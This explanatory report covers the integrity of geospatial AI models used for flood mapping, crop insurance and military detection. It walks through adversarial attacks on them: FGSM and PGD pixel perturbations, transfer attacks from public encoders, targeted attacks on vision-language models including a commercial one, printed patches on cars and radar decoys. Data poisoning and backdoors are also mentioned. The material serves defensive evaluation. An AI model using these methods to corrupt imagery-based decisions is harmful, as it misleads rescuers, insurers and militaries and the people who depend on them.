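# Integrity of geospatial AI models used for high-stakes public decisions

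## From satellite image to public decision

Geospatial AI models are machine-learning models that turn satellite or aerial images into labels, maps or answers. Governments use them to find flooded streets and damaged buildings, insurers use them to settle claims for failed crops, and armed forces use them to pick out ships and vehicles. The official who acts on the result has usually not been to the place and often has not looked at the image, so the decision depends heavily on the integrity of the output. An output has integrity if it reflects the real scene and nothing has changed it, by accident or on purpose, between the sensor and the decision.

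A satellite sensor records light or radar echoes, a ground station receives the data, and a processing centre corrects them into a usable image. In the AI model, an encoder turns the image into numbers and a head turns those numbers into a map. A rule then determines what action to take based on the map. To follow one image through these steps, suppose a river has burst its banks and a civil protection office has to decide by evening which villages get boats.

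### The image

The office might start with images from Sentinel-2, the European satellites that photograph the world's land in 13 spectral bands. A spectral band is a range of wavelengths whose brightness the sensor records separately. A phone camera has three, for red, green and blue. Sentinel-2's bands include blue at 493 nanometres, near-infrared at 842, and shortwave infrared at 1,610 and 2,190, according to the documentation of the Disasters Charter, under which space agencies supply images after catastrophes. The infrared bands help distinguish muddy floodwater from wet soil. The two look much alike to the eye, but water absorbs nearly all shortwave infrared light, while soil reflects a fair part of it.

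Pixel size limits what anyone can find in a satellite image. Four of the Sentinel-2 bands have 10-metre pixels, six have 20-metre pixels and three have 60-metre pixels. A 10-metre pixel covers 100 square metres, roughly the footprint of one house. Pixels of that size are small enough to map a flooded district or a wheat field but too large to show a cracked roof. To find damage that small, agencies use commercial satellites with pixels well under a metre.

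Floods also often come with clouds, which block the reflected sunlight that an optical sensor like Sentinel-2's depends on. A radar satellite such as Sentinel-1 sends out its own microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. The image shows texture and shape more than colour. Smooth water reflects the pulse away from the satellite and appears dark, while a steel ship reflects it back and appears bright.

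The office never receives raw data. The European Space Agency (ESA) page *Products and Algorithms* lists the processing steps. Level-0 is the compressed raw data. At Level-1A, software unpacks the data and roughly aligns the bands. At Level-1B, it corrects the brightness values and refines the viewing geometry using ground control points, which are landmarks with known coordinates. At Level-1C, it puts each pixel in its correct place on the map and adds masks for cloud, land and water. At Level-2A, as ESA's *Level-2* explains, it removes atmospheric effects such as haze so that the values describe only the ground.

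According to ESA's *Processing Levels*, the ground segment (the stations and computers behind the satellites) runs quality checks on each product and releases only Level-1C and Level-2A. Outside users therefore cannot compare the released pixels with the raw ones, so they depend on ESA's checks and on the file arriving unaltered. Users may also do the last correction themselves with ESA's toolbox, so two offices using data from the same overpass can give the same model slightly different numbers.

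### The encoder and the head

Agencies use four main kinds of image analysis. Scene classification gives one label to a whole tile, such as "farmland" or "port". Segmentation labels every pixel, which produces the outline of the water that the boat crews need. Object detection draws a box round each ship, vehicle or building. Change detection compares two images of one place and maps the differences. Huang and Hu (2026), in *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, note that segmentation and detection typically need substantially more hand-labelled training data than scene classification does. Nobody has such data in the first hours of a flood.

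The field has responded to that shortage with geospatial foundation models. These are large encoders that developers pretrain on huge numbers of unlabelled Earth-observation images and others reuse for many tasks. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) rated 89 of them.

Prithvi-EO-2.0, built by NASA, IBM and partners, shows how the pretraining works. Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Prithvi-EO-2.0*, assembled 4.2 million samples from Landsat and Sentinel-2, each a stack of four images of the same spot taken one to six months apart. They used the six bands that both satellite families record, at 30-metre pixels. The training software cuts each stack into small patches and hides some of them. The encoder processes the visible patches, and a second network, the decoder, fills in the hidden ones. The software adjusts both networks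 to shrink the average squared difference between the filled-in and true pixel values, so no one has to label the images. To fill gaps well, the network has to learn regularities such as how fields green and fade over a year, and the encoder keeps them when the developers discard the decoder.

The encoder turns an image or a place into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. AlphaEarth Foundations, Google DeepMind's model, combines optical, radar and other sources into 64 numbers for each 10-metre square. Google warns users of the published dataset that these 64 bands "are not independently interpretable" and work only together. The closeness of two embeddings is meaningful, so the office can detect change by comparing embeddings of the same square from two different years. Each embedding has length 1, so multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products gives the cosine of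 the angle between them. The result is 1 if nothing changed, and smaller the more the place has altered.

The head is the small, task-specific part that turns embeddings into a label or a map. The simplest head is a weighted sum with 64 weights and one constant, where a positive total means "water" and a negative total means "dry". These 65 learned numbers are added on top of an encoder that, in AlphaEarth's case, has about 480 million. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEarth Foundations*, trained similarly small heads, and others that copy the label of the nearest known example, on at most 300 labelled points per class. Across 15 mapping tests, their embeddings reduced errors by about 24% on average compared with the next-best method.

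An encoder is frozen if the developers of a head leave its weights unchanged. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (Vinge, Belenguer-Plomer and colleagues, 2026) applies a frozen encoder from a model called TerraMind to radar images. The encoder divides each image into 196 patches and produces 768 numbers for each, which the researchers averaged across patches into one list of 768. A head made of 500 decision trees then used this list to predict whether the image contained a ship. On 18,970 unseen examples it reached an AUC of 0.95, which means that a randomly chosen image with a ship scored higher than a randomly chosen image without one 95% of the time. Estimating position was harder, with a median error of around 300 metres for ships longer than 100 metres.

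### The map, the rule and the action

Turning a score into an action requires a rule, and someone has to choose it. The civil protection office might send boats wherever the map marks more than a fifth of the built-up area as water. A village at 21% would then get boats and one at 19% would not. A few wrong pixels can therefore change the decision for a village close to the threshold, while thousands can leave it unchanged for a village far from it.

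The rule also has to account for how common the target is. Half of the test images in the ship study contained a ship, which is reasonable for comparing methods but doesn't reflect conditions on the open sea. A hypothetical detector catches 90% of ships and raises a false alarm on 10% of empty images. If half the images have ships, nine alarms in ten are real. If one image in a hundred has a ship, 10,000 images give 90 true alarms and 990 false ones, so only one alarm in twelve is real. A patrol commander would be right to trust the detector's alarms in the first case but not in the second.

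### Why many agencies share one encoder

Prithvi's larger version took about 58,000 hours of graphics-processor time to train, and few ministries will commit that much computing. Cost is now a weaker reason to reuse an existing model, though. In October 2026 the research institute Ai2 estimated that the final training run of its newest model cost about $2,720 in rented processor time. Convenience is a stronger reason, because developers now also run their encoders over the whole planet and give away the results. With *OlmoEarth v1.3*, Ai2 has published an embedding for every 10-metre pixel on Earth's land, so a user only has to train a small classifier on the embeddings, using an ordinary computer.

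*Earth Embeddings as Products* (Fang, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) stresses the difference between a model, which users can run on images they choose, and a precomputed embedding product, which is limited to the images its maker chose. AlphaEarth's published layers each summarise a calendar year, so they can't show last night's flood. The office would need a model it can run itself, such as Prithvi. For questions that don't need recent images, the precomputed products are very attractive. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025) lists the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the Group on Earth Observations and the Brazilian mapping network MapBiomas among the users, after a year of tests with more than 50 organisations.

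Sharing an encoder creates a common point of failure. If the encoder gives two kinds of ground nearly the same numbers, every head built on it will confuse them, however carefully each agency trained its own. Agreement between two agencies' maps is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, since both maps may contain the same error.

It also becomes hard to know what data went into a map. Google's published embeddings come from version 2.1 of AlphaEarth, but Brown and colleagues evaluated version 2.0. Google reports no notable change in evaluation scores, but the newer version also trained on the US Department of Agriculture's Cropland Data Layer, a national crop map. Checking an American crop map made from these embeddings against that layer is therefore not an independent test. One conservation scientist surveyed by Young and colleagues had run into the same problem, and said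 it was "really hard" to find good training data that does not already rely on remote sensing.

### Integrity, accuracy and secrecy

Accuracy is the share of test cases a model gets right, while integrity is a property of a single output and the process that produced it. A model that is 95% accurate can still give an office a worthless map if someone swaps the image file, and its accuracy score will not change. A correct output can also lack integrity. If a farmer doctors an image to show a drought and there really was one, the model's answer is right, but it no longer depends on the condition of the field.

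Secrecy concerns who can see the data or the model, and it is separate from integrity. Public Sentinel images can be intact, and a classified image can be fake. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, also separates integrity violations from privacy compromises, which include the theft of training data or model weights. Its notion of an integrity violation is narrower than the one used here. It covers only "deliberate interference" that bends a model's predictions towards an adversary's aim, and it excludes plain inaccuracy. That makes sense for a security taxonomy, but the definition here includes accidents because it makes no difference to a village without boats whether anyone intended the error.

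### Four ways to a wrong answer

An attacker at prediction time alters the model's input but not the model itself, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. The attacker can edit the image file's pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, but this requires access to the file somewhere between the processing centre and the encoder. Altering the ground with paint, tarpaulins or decoys before the satellite captures the image requires no access to any computer.

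Training-time attacks come earlier. The attacker either corrupts the training images or their labels, which is called data poisoning, or tampers with the model's weights or code. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted this way and activated by a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input, since the attacker has to plant the trigger during training and then present it to the model again. They also warn that organisations become more vulnerable as they rely more on pretrained models, which include the shared encoders described on the previous pages.

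A model may work perfectly on a forged image and accurately describe something that did not happen. The image may be fabricated, or it may be real but labelled with a false date or place. Making the model more robust does not help. Researchers came to this threat late. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022) believed that *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* was the first systematic review of its subject, and forged images were not among its five headings.

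Many failures involve no attacker. The most common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Szwarcman and colleagues excluded every sample with more than 20% cloudy pixels from Prithvi's training set. This filter is reasonable and may do no harm, but it makes a flood photographed through broken cloud unlike most of the encoder's training data. Failures also occur when a model or its user relies on an outdated map of buildings or fields.

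Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack they know the model's internals, and in a black-box attack they do not, though they may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. Open pretrained encoders create an intermediate case, because anyone can download Prithvi or OlmoEarth and study the whole system except the agency's small head. AlphaEarth's weights are proprietary, so neither attackers nor outside auditors can study them this way. Closed weights are only a partial protection, because in a transfer attack the attacker computes the alteration on one model and uses it against another.

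### Who gains, and what they can reach

Hardly anyone can tamper with a satellite, but many people can change what is on the ground beneath it, and some can alter the records used to train a head. In the ship study, for example, Vinge and colleagues took their labels from the identity signals that ships broadcast, which a crew can switch off or fake. Ships that weren't broadcasting when the satellite passed were therefore labeled as empty sea in the training data. Vinge and colleagues acknowledge this, and it matters little for a test on American ports. But a navy that wanted a model to miss its ships would have a reason to switch off their signals.

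| Field | The decision | Who gains from an error | Links that party can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster response | Where rescue teams and relief money go first | Often nobody; sometimes a local authority or contractor who wants a larger share of the aid | Damage reports that serve as labels; images passed on outside official channels |
| Crop insurance | Whether a field or district gets a payout, and how much | The farmer, if the model finds a loss that did not happen; the insurer, if it misses a real one | Farmer: the field itself and the declarations of what grows there. Insurer: the choice of images, head and payout rule |
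| Defence | Whether a ship, vehicle or building counts as a military object | The opposing force, which wants real targets missed or false ones struck | The ground scene, ship broadcasts, public training data and open encoders; a state can also forge images |

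## Small pixel changes that make models misread images

An attacker who gets hold of an image file between the processing centre and the encoder can change the model's answer without adding a flood or erasing a ship. Shifting pixel values by one or two brightness levels can be enough, if each shift is in the right direction. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) surveyed attacks on satellite and aerial image classifiers, and most were of this digital kind. One reason is surely that studying them takes only a graphics card and a public dataset.

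### The attacker's problem

During training, software measures how wrong a model's answers are with a number called the loss. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the correct label with high confidence, and it grows as the confidence moves to other labels. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. Write x for the image, with its values scaled to run from 0 to 1, y for the correct label, f for the model, L for the loss and δ for the change. The attacker's problem is then:

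maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input value i

The limit ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any input value. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so researchers write budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 2/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to two levels, and in practice nearly all of them change. A second condition keeps x + δ between 0 (black) and 1 (white), because an image file can't store values outside that range.

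This version of the attack is untargeted, so it succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and lowers the loss for that label instead. Targeted attacks are harder but more useful to someone with a stake in the decision. For example, a contractor who wants relief money sent to a particular district gains little from random mistakes in a damage map.

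### A worked example

A simple flood model could apply a weighted sum, like the one in the water-or-dry head, directly to the pixels and classify a tile as flooded when the total is positive. A tile of 224 by 224 pixels with three bands has 150,528 values, each with its own weight. If a village's tile scores 2.0 and the absolute values of the weights add up to 600, the average absolute weight is about 0.004, so a typical pixel has almost no influence on the answer.

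The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by one brightness level, 1/255, and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these changes pushes the score down a tiny bit. Together they lower it by 600/255, or about 2.35, and the score drops from 2.0 to −0.35. The village is now "dry". (Pixels that are already pure black or pure white may have no room to move, which shaves a little off the total.)

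If someone makes changes of the same size but chooses each direction at random, their effects mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift in the score is 600/(255 × √150,528), or about 0.006, nearly 400 times smaller than the attacker's. The damage comes almost entirely from knowing which way to push each pixel, which in this model means knowing the signs of the weights.

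A tile with a score of 10 would need changes of a little over four levels, which are still hard to see. An attacker therefore needs larger changes to alter a confident answer than a marginal one, but not so much larger that an agency could assume its confident answers are safe.

### One step or many

A neural network is not a weighted sum, but for very small changes around a given image it behaves roughly like one. The gradient of the loss plays the part of the weights. It has one number for each input value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises when that value rises. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

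altered image = clip( x + ε · sign(∇ₓL) )

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, "sign" keeps only its direction for each value, and "clip" limits values to the valid range. FGSM finds the best attack on the weighted sum above, but it often falls short on a real network because the gradient is only accurate close to the original image and FGSM uses its whole budget in one step.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

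new δ = project( δ + α · sign(∇L) )

PGD starts from a random point within the budget and moves every value by a small step α. If a value goes past ε, the projection resets it to the limit. Iterated FGSM does the same but starts from the unaltered image.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) compares these methods on six models that map changes between two dates. The budget was 2/255 throughout, and PGD took ten steps of 0.5/255. The paper reports how far each method lowered a model's F-score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, as a percentage of the model's normal score. Random noise lowered it by at most 0.05%, shifting the images by up to a pixel by 1.4% to 3.2%, FGSM by 47% to 60%, and PGD by 85% to 90%. Iterated FGSM did about as much damage as PGD, so the random start hardly mattered here.

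The noise in that comparison was weaker than the attack, with a standard deviation a quarter of the budget. This difference doesn't account for the models' vulnerability to the attack, since the worked example shows that uncoordinated changes have little effect even at full strength. But the comparison doesn't show how the models would perform under the much rougher disturbances that real sensors and weather produce.

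Mei and colleagues tested both kinds of disturbance on other tasks, using AID, a public set of aerial scenes in 30 classes, and DOTA, a public set for object detection. They added several types of sensor-like noise and simulated fog, rain and snow, and separately ran white-box attacks. Swin-T, a compact transformer network, ranked first for scene classification in each of the three weather conditions, but it wasn't in the top five under PGD. Neither was ResNet-152, the most accurate network on clean images. AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, reduced every classifier's accuracy to below 0.05%, too low for a useful ranking. A bad-weather test therefore gives an agency almost no information about how well a model would resist an attacker.

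### The first satellite experiment

Research on adversarial examples began with everyday photographs. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) extended it to visible-light satellite images in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, to their knowledge for the first time. They considered faint changes to a whole scene implausible for an attacker who would eventually have to work on the ground, because one image can span more than ten kilometres. They instead limited the area of the change and let the pixels inside it take any colour.

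The attack digitally pasted an opaque square, 30, 40 or 50 metres wide, into the middle of each image. The square was made up of half-metre cells, and software followed the gradient to adjust the colour of each cell until the classifier leaned towards a chosen label. The four target labels were crop field, hospital, office building and park. The test covered 66 places from a public collection called Functional Map of the World. Each place had at least eight usable images from different dates, and the classifier had labelled all of them correctly before the attack.

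When Czaja and colleagues designed the square using only the first image of a place, the classifier gave the chosen label for 11.9% of images with the smallest square and 19.2% with the largest. When they used the first four images, the rates rose to 31.3% and 53.1%. Counting any wrong label as a success, the rates across all six set-ups ranged from 38.1% to 67.3%. Some of the improvement from using four images may come from the scoring, which covered the whole sequence, including the design images. Four design images can make up half of a sequence. The rest of the improvement is plausible because vegetation, shadows and the exact alignment of the image change between passes, so a square that works on one date can fail on the next. One square made the classifier label a helipad as an office building in the first image but had no effect in the second, although the two images look nearly identical.

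These results apply only to good viewing conditions, because the team kept only images with a high sun, little cloud and a camera pointing nearly straight down. Later surveys have also described the experiment inaccurately. Mei and colleagues list it as an invisible change spread over the whole image, but it was a visible square in the middle.

### Change maps with the right outline and the wrong labels

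Most early work concerned models that give one label to a whole tile. Yu and colleagues studied semantic change detection, which is closer to what a planning office or disaster agency would use. The model receives images of one place from two dates and produces a land-cover map for each date, plus a mask of the pixels that changed. The final product keeps the land-cover labels only inside the mask, showing, for instance, that a patch changed from cropland to buildings. The four test datasets ranged from city images with 10-centimetre pixels to Landsat scenes of dryland with 30-metre pixels.

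PGD, limited to changes of two brightness levels in both images, cut the final product's F-score, averaged over the datasets, from 61.5–76.0 to 8.0–11.3, depending on the model. The mask's F-score fell much less, from 71–81 to 52–61, a loss of 23% to 32%.

This failure is hard to spot by eye because many of the outlines still mark places that really changed, but the labels describe the change wrongly. On three of the four datasets, over 95% of the real changes that the models still flagged had the wrong before-and-after pair of labels. On the Landsat set, it was between 70% and 91%. Some of those pairs would have been wrong without any attack, since the models were already far from perfect, but not nearly as many.

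The mask stayed stable in the first experiment because the attack didn't target it. When Yu and colleagues targeted the mask, it lost 70% to 86% of its score. An attacker can choose which output to target, so a test that attacks only one can make the others look sturdier than they are.

Yu and colleagues then let the attacker alter only one of the two images. Agencies often compare a picture from their own archive with a new one from elsewhere, and may guard one much better than the other. PGD still removed 60% to 73% of the final score when it altered only the earlier image, and 53% to 70% when it altered only the later one. Altering the earlier image also removed 30% to 59% of the score for the later date's labels, even though the later image was untouched, and the reverse effect was about as large.

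Part of this crossover comes from the design of the task. The model needs both images to work out the mask, and the final labels for each date appear only inside the mask, so a change to either image can disturb both sets of labels. It is unknown whether models with looser links between the two dates would resist better. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the six models differed in too many ways to tell.

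### Attacking a model the attacker has never seen

Everything so far assumes a white-box attacker. An attacker without the model's weights cannot compute its gradients and has two options. The first is to query the model with many slightly different versions of an image and estimate the gradient from how the output changes. Xu and Ghamisi (2022) point out in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* that this can take a very large number of queries. It also requires query access, which outsiders presumably don't have to a ministry's internal flood mapper. The second is a transfer attack from a stand-in model, known as a surrogate.

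A "universal" perturbation usually means one fixed pattern that an attacker can add to almost any image. Xu and Ghamisi instead make a separate pattern for each image, and use "universal" to mean that the altered image fools many different models.

Their method builds on the observation that the first layers of different networks produce rather similar features, such as edges and textures, while the later layers diverge. An attack on the early features should therefore transfer between networks better than an attack on the final answer. They average ten training images, each from a different category, into a blur that belongs to no category. They then alter the victim image step by step until its early features in the surrogate resemble those of the blur. The method still uses the ordinary loss, with a very small weight, and each step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps. A variant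 stacks strips from the ten images instead of averaging them.

The blur method caused far more errors than the standard methods. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a quite different model, Inception-v3, as the target, it caused errors on 71% of images in the UCM land-use dataset, compared with 32% for iterated FGSM.

Xu and Ghamisi published their altered images as a test set called UAE-RS. The 15 networks other than the surrogate were 90% to 98% accurate on the unaltered UCM images and 17% to 41% accurate on the altered ones. On the altered AID images, accuracy fell to between 6% and 23%. Results varied more for models that label every pixel, which lost 33 to 70 points of F-score on aerial images of the German town of Vaihingen and 12 to 40 points on satellite images of Zurich.

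Xu and Ghamisi define the success rate as the share of test images that the model gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without an attack. AlexNet misreads 9.7% of the unaltered UCM images, so the success rate against it would be 9.7% even with no attack. The accuracy figures above avoid this problem because they show accuracy before and after the attack. A separate limitation is that the surrogates learned from the same training images as the target models. The claim that the attack works "without any knowledge" of the target is true of the target's weights and architecture, but an attacker who has its training data knows quite a lot about it.

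Yu and colleagues got a very different result in August 2026. They computed PGD changes on each of their six change-detection models and tested them on the other five. The average loss was 4.4%, compared with 88.1% when the changes were tested on the model used to compute them. Some changes had almost no effect on the other models.

Yu and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that an agency is safe as long as it keeps its weights secret. They used plain PGD with one surrogate at a time and a budget of only two levels, and did not try methods that improve transfer, such as attacking early features or combining several surrogates. Their 4.4% is better read as what an attacker could achieve with little effort. The strongest transfer, 26.6%, was between two models built around the same encoder design, and the second strongest, 12.8%, was between the same pair in the opposite direction.

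### Public encoders as a way in

If sharing an encoder design helps an attacker, sharing the weights should help much more, and agencies that build on the same public encoder share its weights. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested how successful an attacker could be knowing only which public encoder the victim's model was built on.

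Bai and colleagues took four networks that others had pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, froze most of each network, and retrained the last one or three layers to classify UCM or AID scenes. Their attack on these networks used the public encoder and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, but not the retrained layers or any satellite images.

The attack picks one neuron, one of the numbers that the encoder passes to the head. It then searches for a single pattern δ that drives this neuron to an abnormally high value t when added to any photograph x. It does this by minimising the average of (t − φ(x + δ))² over the photographs, where φ is the neuron's output. The best setting for t was the neuron's usual average plus ten standard deviations. In a trial on one neuron of ResNet-50, this setting reduced the attacked model's accuracy to 5%, while a target in the thousands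 reduced it only to 18%. A stronger version pushes 12 neurons together, which the software selects because their outputs are statistically related.

The finished patterns are universal, and Bai and colleagues added the same few to every satellite test image, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The one-neuron attack lowered accuracy by an average of 63 percentage points on UCM and 70 on AID. With 12 neurons, the losses were about 75 and 80 points. ResNet-50's accuracy on UCM, for example, fell from 94% to 14%.

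This works on a frozen encoder because the head is a small function of the encoder's outputs and learned its weights from their normal values. If one output is ten standard deviations above its average, it can outweigh everything else in the head's sum. The attacker knows the head wasn't trained on inputs like this, but not which label it will produce.

Bai and colleagues also tested the patterns on victim models with other encoders. Patterns made with ResNet-18 lowered these models' accuracy by an average of 52 points on UCM and 64 on AID. Bai and colleagues describe the victims as sharing no architectural or training similarities with the source, but they include ResNet-50, which has a similar architecture to ResNet-18. Accuracy also fell sharply for less related networks, such as EfficientNet, which dropped from 90% to 41% on UCM.

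This is the most worrying result of the group for an agency with limited resources. The attacker can prepare the pattern months ahead, on one computer, without knowing which image the agency will use or what task its model's head performs. Bai and colleagues tested older networks trained on photographs, not geospatial foundation models, but their method requires only downloadable weights, such as Prithvi's. The main reservation is that the method allows pixel changes of up to sixteen levels, eight times what Yu and colleagues allowed, and changes of that size can show up as faint mottling on smooth surfaces such as open water.

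### Models that describe images in words

Some newer systems use vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model so that an analyst can ask questions about an image in plain language. The image encoder is again a good place to attack. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to make such models describe a different image from the one they were given.

The attack starts with the real image and a target image whose description the model is meant to give. Its surrogates are five versions of CLIP, a publicly available model that matches pictures with text. Over 300 steps, with a budget of 16/255, the software changes the real image so that its embedding in all five versions moves towards the target's. It matches the summary of the whole image, and it matches the details by aligning the half of the image patches with the most pull towards the target with the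 target's patches. In each step it shuffles blocks of the image at random, which discourages solutions that work for only one layout.

Fu and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of scenes from two public datasets, with each dataset supplying the targets in turn. They asked each model to describe the altered image in one sentence. A separate language model then rated how similar that description was to the same model's description of the target. The attack counted as successful if the rating was above 0.5, which no unaltered image reached. Success rates ranged from 73% to 88% for three general-purpose open models. GeoChat and TEOChat, two models built for satellite images, were about as vulnerable, at 71% to 75%. In one example, a model described a residential area as a parking lot with cars.

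The attack's success rate against GPT-5-mini, a commercial OpenAI model from 2025, was 50% in one direction and 71% in the other. This result deserves more weight than the higher figures because OpenAI has not published the model's encoder, which makes the test truly black-box. GeoChat and LLaVA, one of the open models, use a CLIP encoder, so the attack on them resembles that of Bai and colleagues, where the attacker can download the public encoder. An older method with the same five surrogates and the same budget had success rates of only 9% and 18% against GPT-5-mini.

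The success criterion is somewhat generous, since a one-sentence caption with a similarity just over 0.5 might still mention half of what is really there. The experiment also did not test answers to specific questions an analyst might ask, such as "Is the bridge standing?" Even so, this was a targeted attack on a closed model, which most researchers would have considered the hardest combination a few years ago.

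### Getting the altered pixels into the file

The headline numbers from these experiments cannot be compared, because each team measured something different and gave the attacker a different starting point.

| Experiment | What the attacker had | Largest change to a value | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czaja and colleagues | The full model | No limit, but only inside a square 30 to 50 metres wide | Share of images given the chosen label; the model had read all of them correctly before |
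| Xu and Ghamisi | A different network trained on the same images | Five steps of size 1 | Share of images misread, including those misread without an attack |
| Bai and colleagues | The public encoder | 16/255 | Percentage points of accuracy lost |
| Yu and colleagues | The full model; in the transfer test, another model for the same task | 2/255 | Share of the normal F-score lost |
| Fu and colleagues | Five public encoders | 16/255 | Share of images whose description came close to the target's |

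In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the altered image directly to the model. A real attacker would first have to get it in among the images the agency uses. An outsider has very little opportunity to do this when the agency downloads Sentinel-2 images directly from the European Space Agency. The opportunity is greater where images arrive through a contractor, a shared drive or a partner organisation, or where the person sending the image has an interest in the result. A staff member with access to the image store could do it most easily, and could probably also find out which encoder the agency uses.

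The altered values then have to survive the agency's own processing. The agency may correct for the atmosphere, reproject the image to its own map grid, cut it into tiles or compress it, and each step changes pixel values by amounts comparable to a budget of one or two levels. Yu and colleagues note that their test leaves out such steps. An attacker who knows the processing chain can include it in the calculation, as Czaja and colleagues did with the rescaling step in front of their classifier, but one who doesn't know it can't be sure the attack will still work. The five experiments also used only three bands at a time, so they don't directly measure the effect on a six-band model like Prithvi. However, the survey by Mei and colleagues records attacks on classifiers for radar and for images with very many bands, so there is no reason to think that extra bands are a defence.

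If no person will look at an image, it is simpler for an attacker with access to the file to swap in an old picture of the same place, which requires no knowledge of the model. Invisible changes are useful when an analyst will look at the image and would notice a swap, but trusts the model for the detailed map. Analysts commonly work this way, so a glance at the image is a poor check for this attack. Comparing the file with a second copy from the original supplier is much better, because a computer can subtract one from the other and immediately reveal a change of even one level in a pixel's value.

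## Patches, paint and decoys on the ground

Comparing an image file with the supplier's copy won't reveal tampering if the attacker changed the ground rather than the file, because both copies show the same altered scene. The attacker needs access only to a roof or field under the satellite's path.

In exchange, the attacker gives up the direct control over pixel values that editing a file allows. When a printed sheet is laid on a car, the printer, sunlight, air, viewing angle and sensor each shift its colours or blur its pattern. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the loss from printing. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found the colours about 46% less vivid than requested.

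A patch on the ground also has to work in whatever picture the camera takes, whereas an attack on an image file only has to work on that one image. In a simulated city, Shrestha and colleagues took 24 views of vehicles from almost directly overhead and designed a separate patch for each. SegFormer-B0, a compact model that labels every pixel, missed the vehicle in all 24. A single patch used for all the views worked in 58% of them, and a version limited to printable colours and shapes worked in 42%. Published pictures of vehicles disappearing from a model's output often use a patch designed for that one image.

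### How many pixels a car fills

Pixel size limits an attacker on the ground more than anything else. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 square metres. The table shows how much of an image that area takes up, and how large a 16-by-16-pixel patch would have to be on the ground.

| Pixel size | What the car fills | Ground size of a 16 by 16 pixel patch | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
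| 5.6 cm (a drone at about 40 m) | 80 by 32 pixels | 0.9 m square | Inspecting single houses; military scouting |
| 30 cm (the sharper commercial satellites) | 15 by 6 pixels | 4.8 m square | Counting damaged buildings; finding vehicles and aircraft |
| 10 m (Sentinel-2) | 8% of one pixel | 160 m square, or 2.56 hectares | Flood extent; crop type; larger ships |
| 30 m (Landsat) | 0.9% of one pixel | 480 m square, or 23 hectares | Land use over whole regions |

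At 10-metre resolution, a pixel records the average of everything inside it. If a car's roof is 100 brightness levels lighter than the road, the parked car raises the pixel by about 8 levels. A pattern painted on the roof has no effect beyond its average colour, because the sensor averages it together with the road.

A printed patch on a vehicle is therefore a concern only for the first two rows. In the last two, an attacker has to alter hectares of land. A farmer can do that, since a four-hectare wheat field covers 400 Sentinel-2 pixels, but it means changing the crop or the soil, which would mislead a human analyst as well.

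Radar is an exception, because an object's brightness in a radar image depends on its shape and material as well as its size. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates joined at right angles, sends the radar pulse straight back to the satellite. A reflector a metre or two across appears as a bright point even though it is much smaller than a pixel, and engineers use them to calibrate radar satellites. Navies have long used the same effect for decoys. People can make such a decoy without knowing anything about the AI model, and it can fool a person reading the image just as well.

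### Printed patches on real cars

Du, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known field test, described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They trained a standard detector, YOLOv3, to find cars from above, then used its internals to compute patterns that lower its "objectness" score, the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. One design was a 1.19 by 0.84 metre sheet for the car's roof, and the other was a set of three 3.2-metre strips to lay on the ground around the car.

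They printed the patterns on coated paper and filmed three cars, from a tenth-floor balcony about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. In the street, the roof sheet lowered the average score by 66% to 80%. In the car park, the reduction was 79% for a blue car in the shade, 49% for a grey car in the sun and 25% for a white one in the sun. The strips had been the stronger design on the computer, but in the street they managed only 57% and 25%. (The text of the paper speaks of reductions up to 85%, but its table stops at 80%.)

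A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still report a car that normally scores 0.9 if its score fell by 25%, to about 0.68, but would miss it if the score fell by 80%, to 0.18. So the test shows that a printed sheet can hide a car from this detector in some conditions but not in others.

The conditions also suited the attacker. Du and colleagues had full knowledge of the detector and designed each pattern using pictures of the same street or car park, taken from the same height. They did not film the cars with a sheet of random colours, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the design rather than from covering the roof. Their digital tests suggest that covering matters, because random patterns cut the scores by 22% to 51%, compared with 71% to 88% for the best designs.

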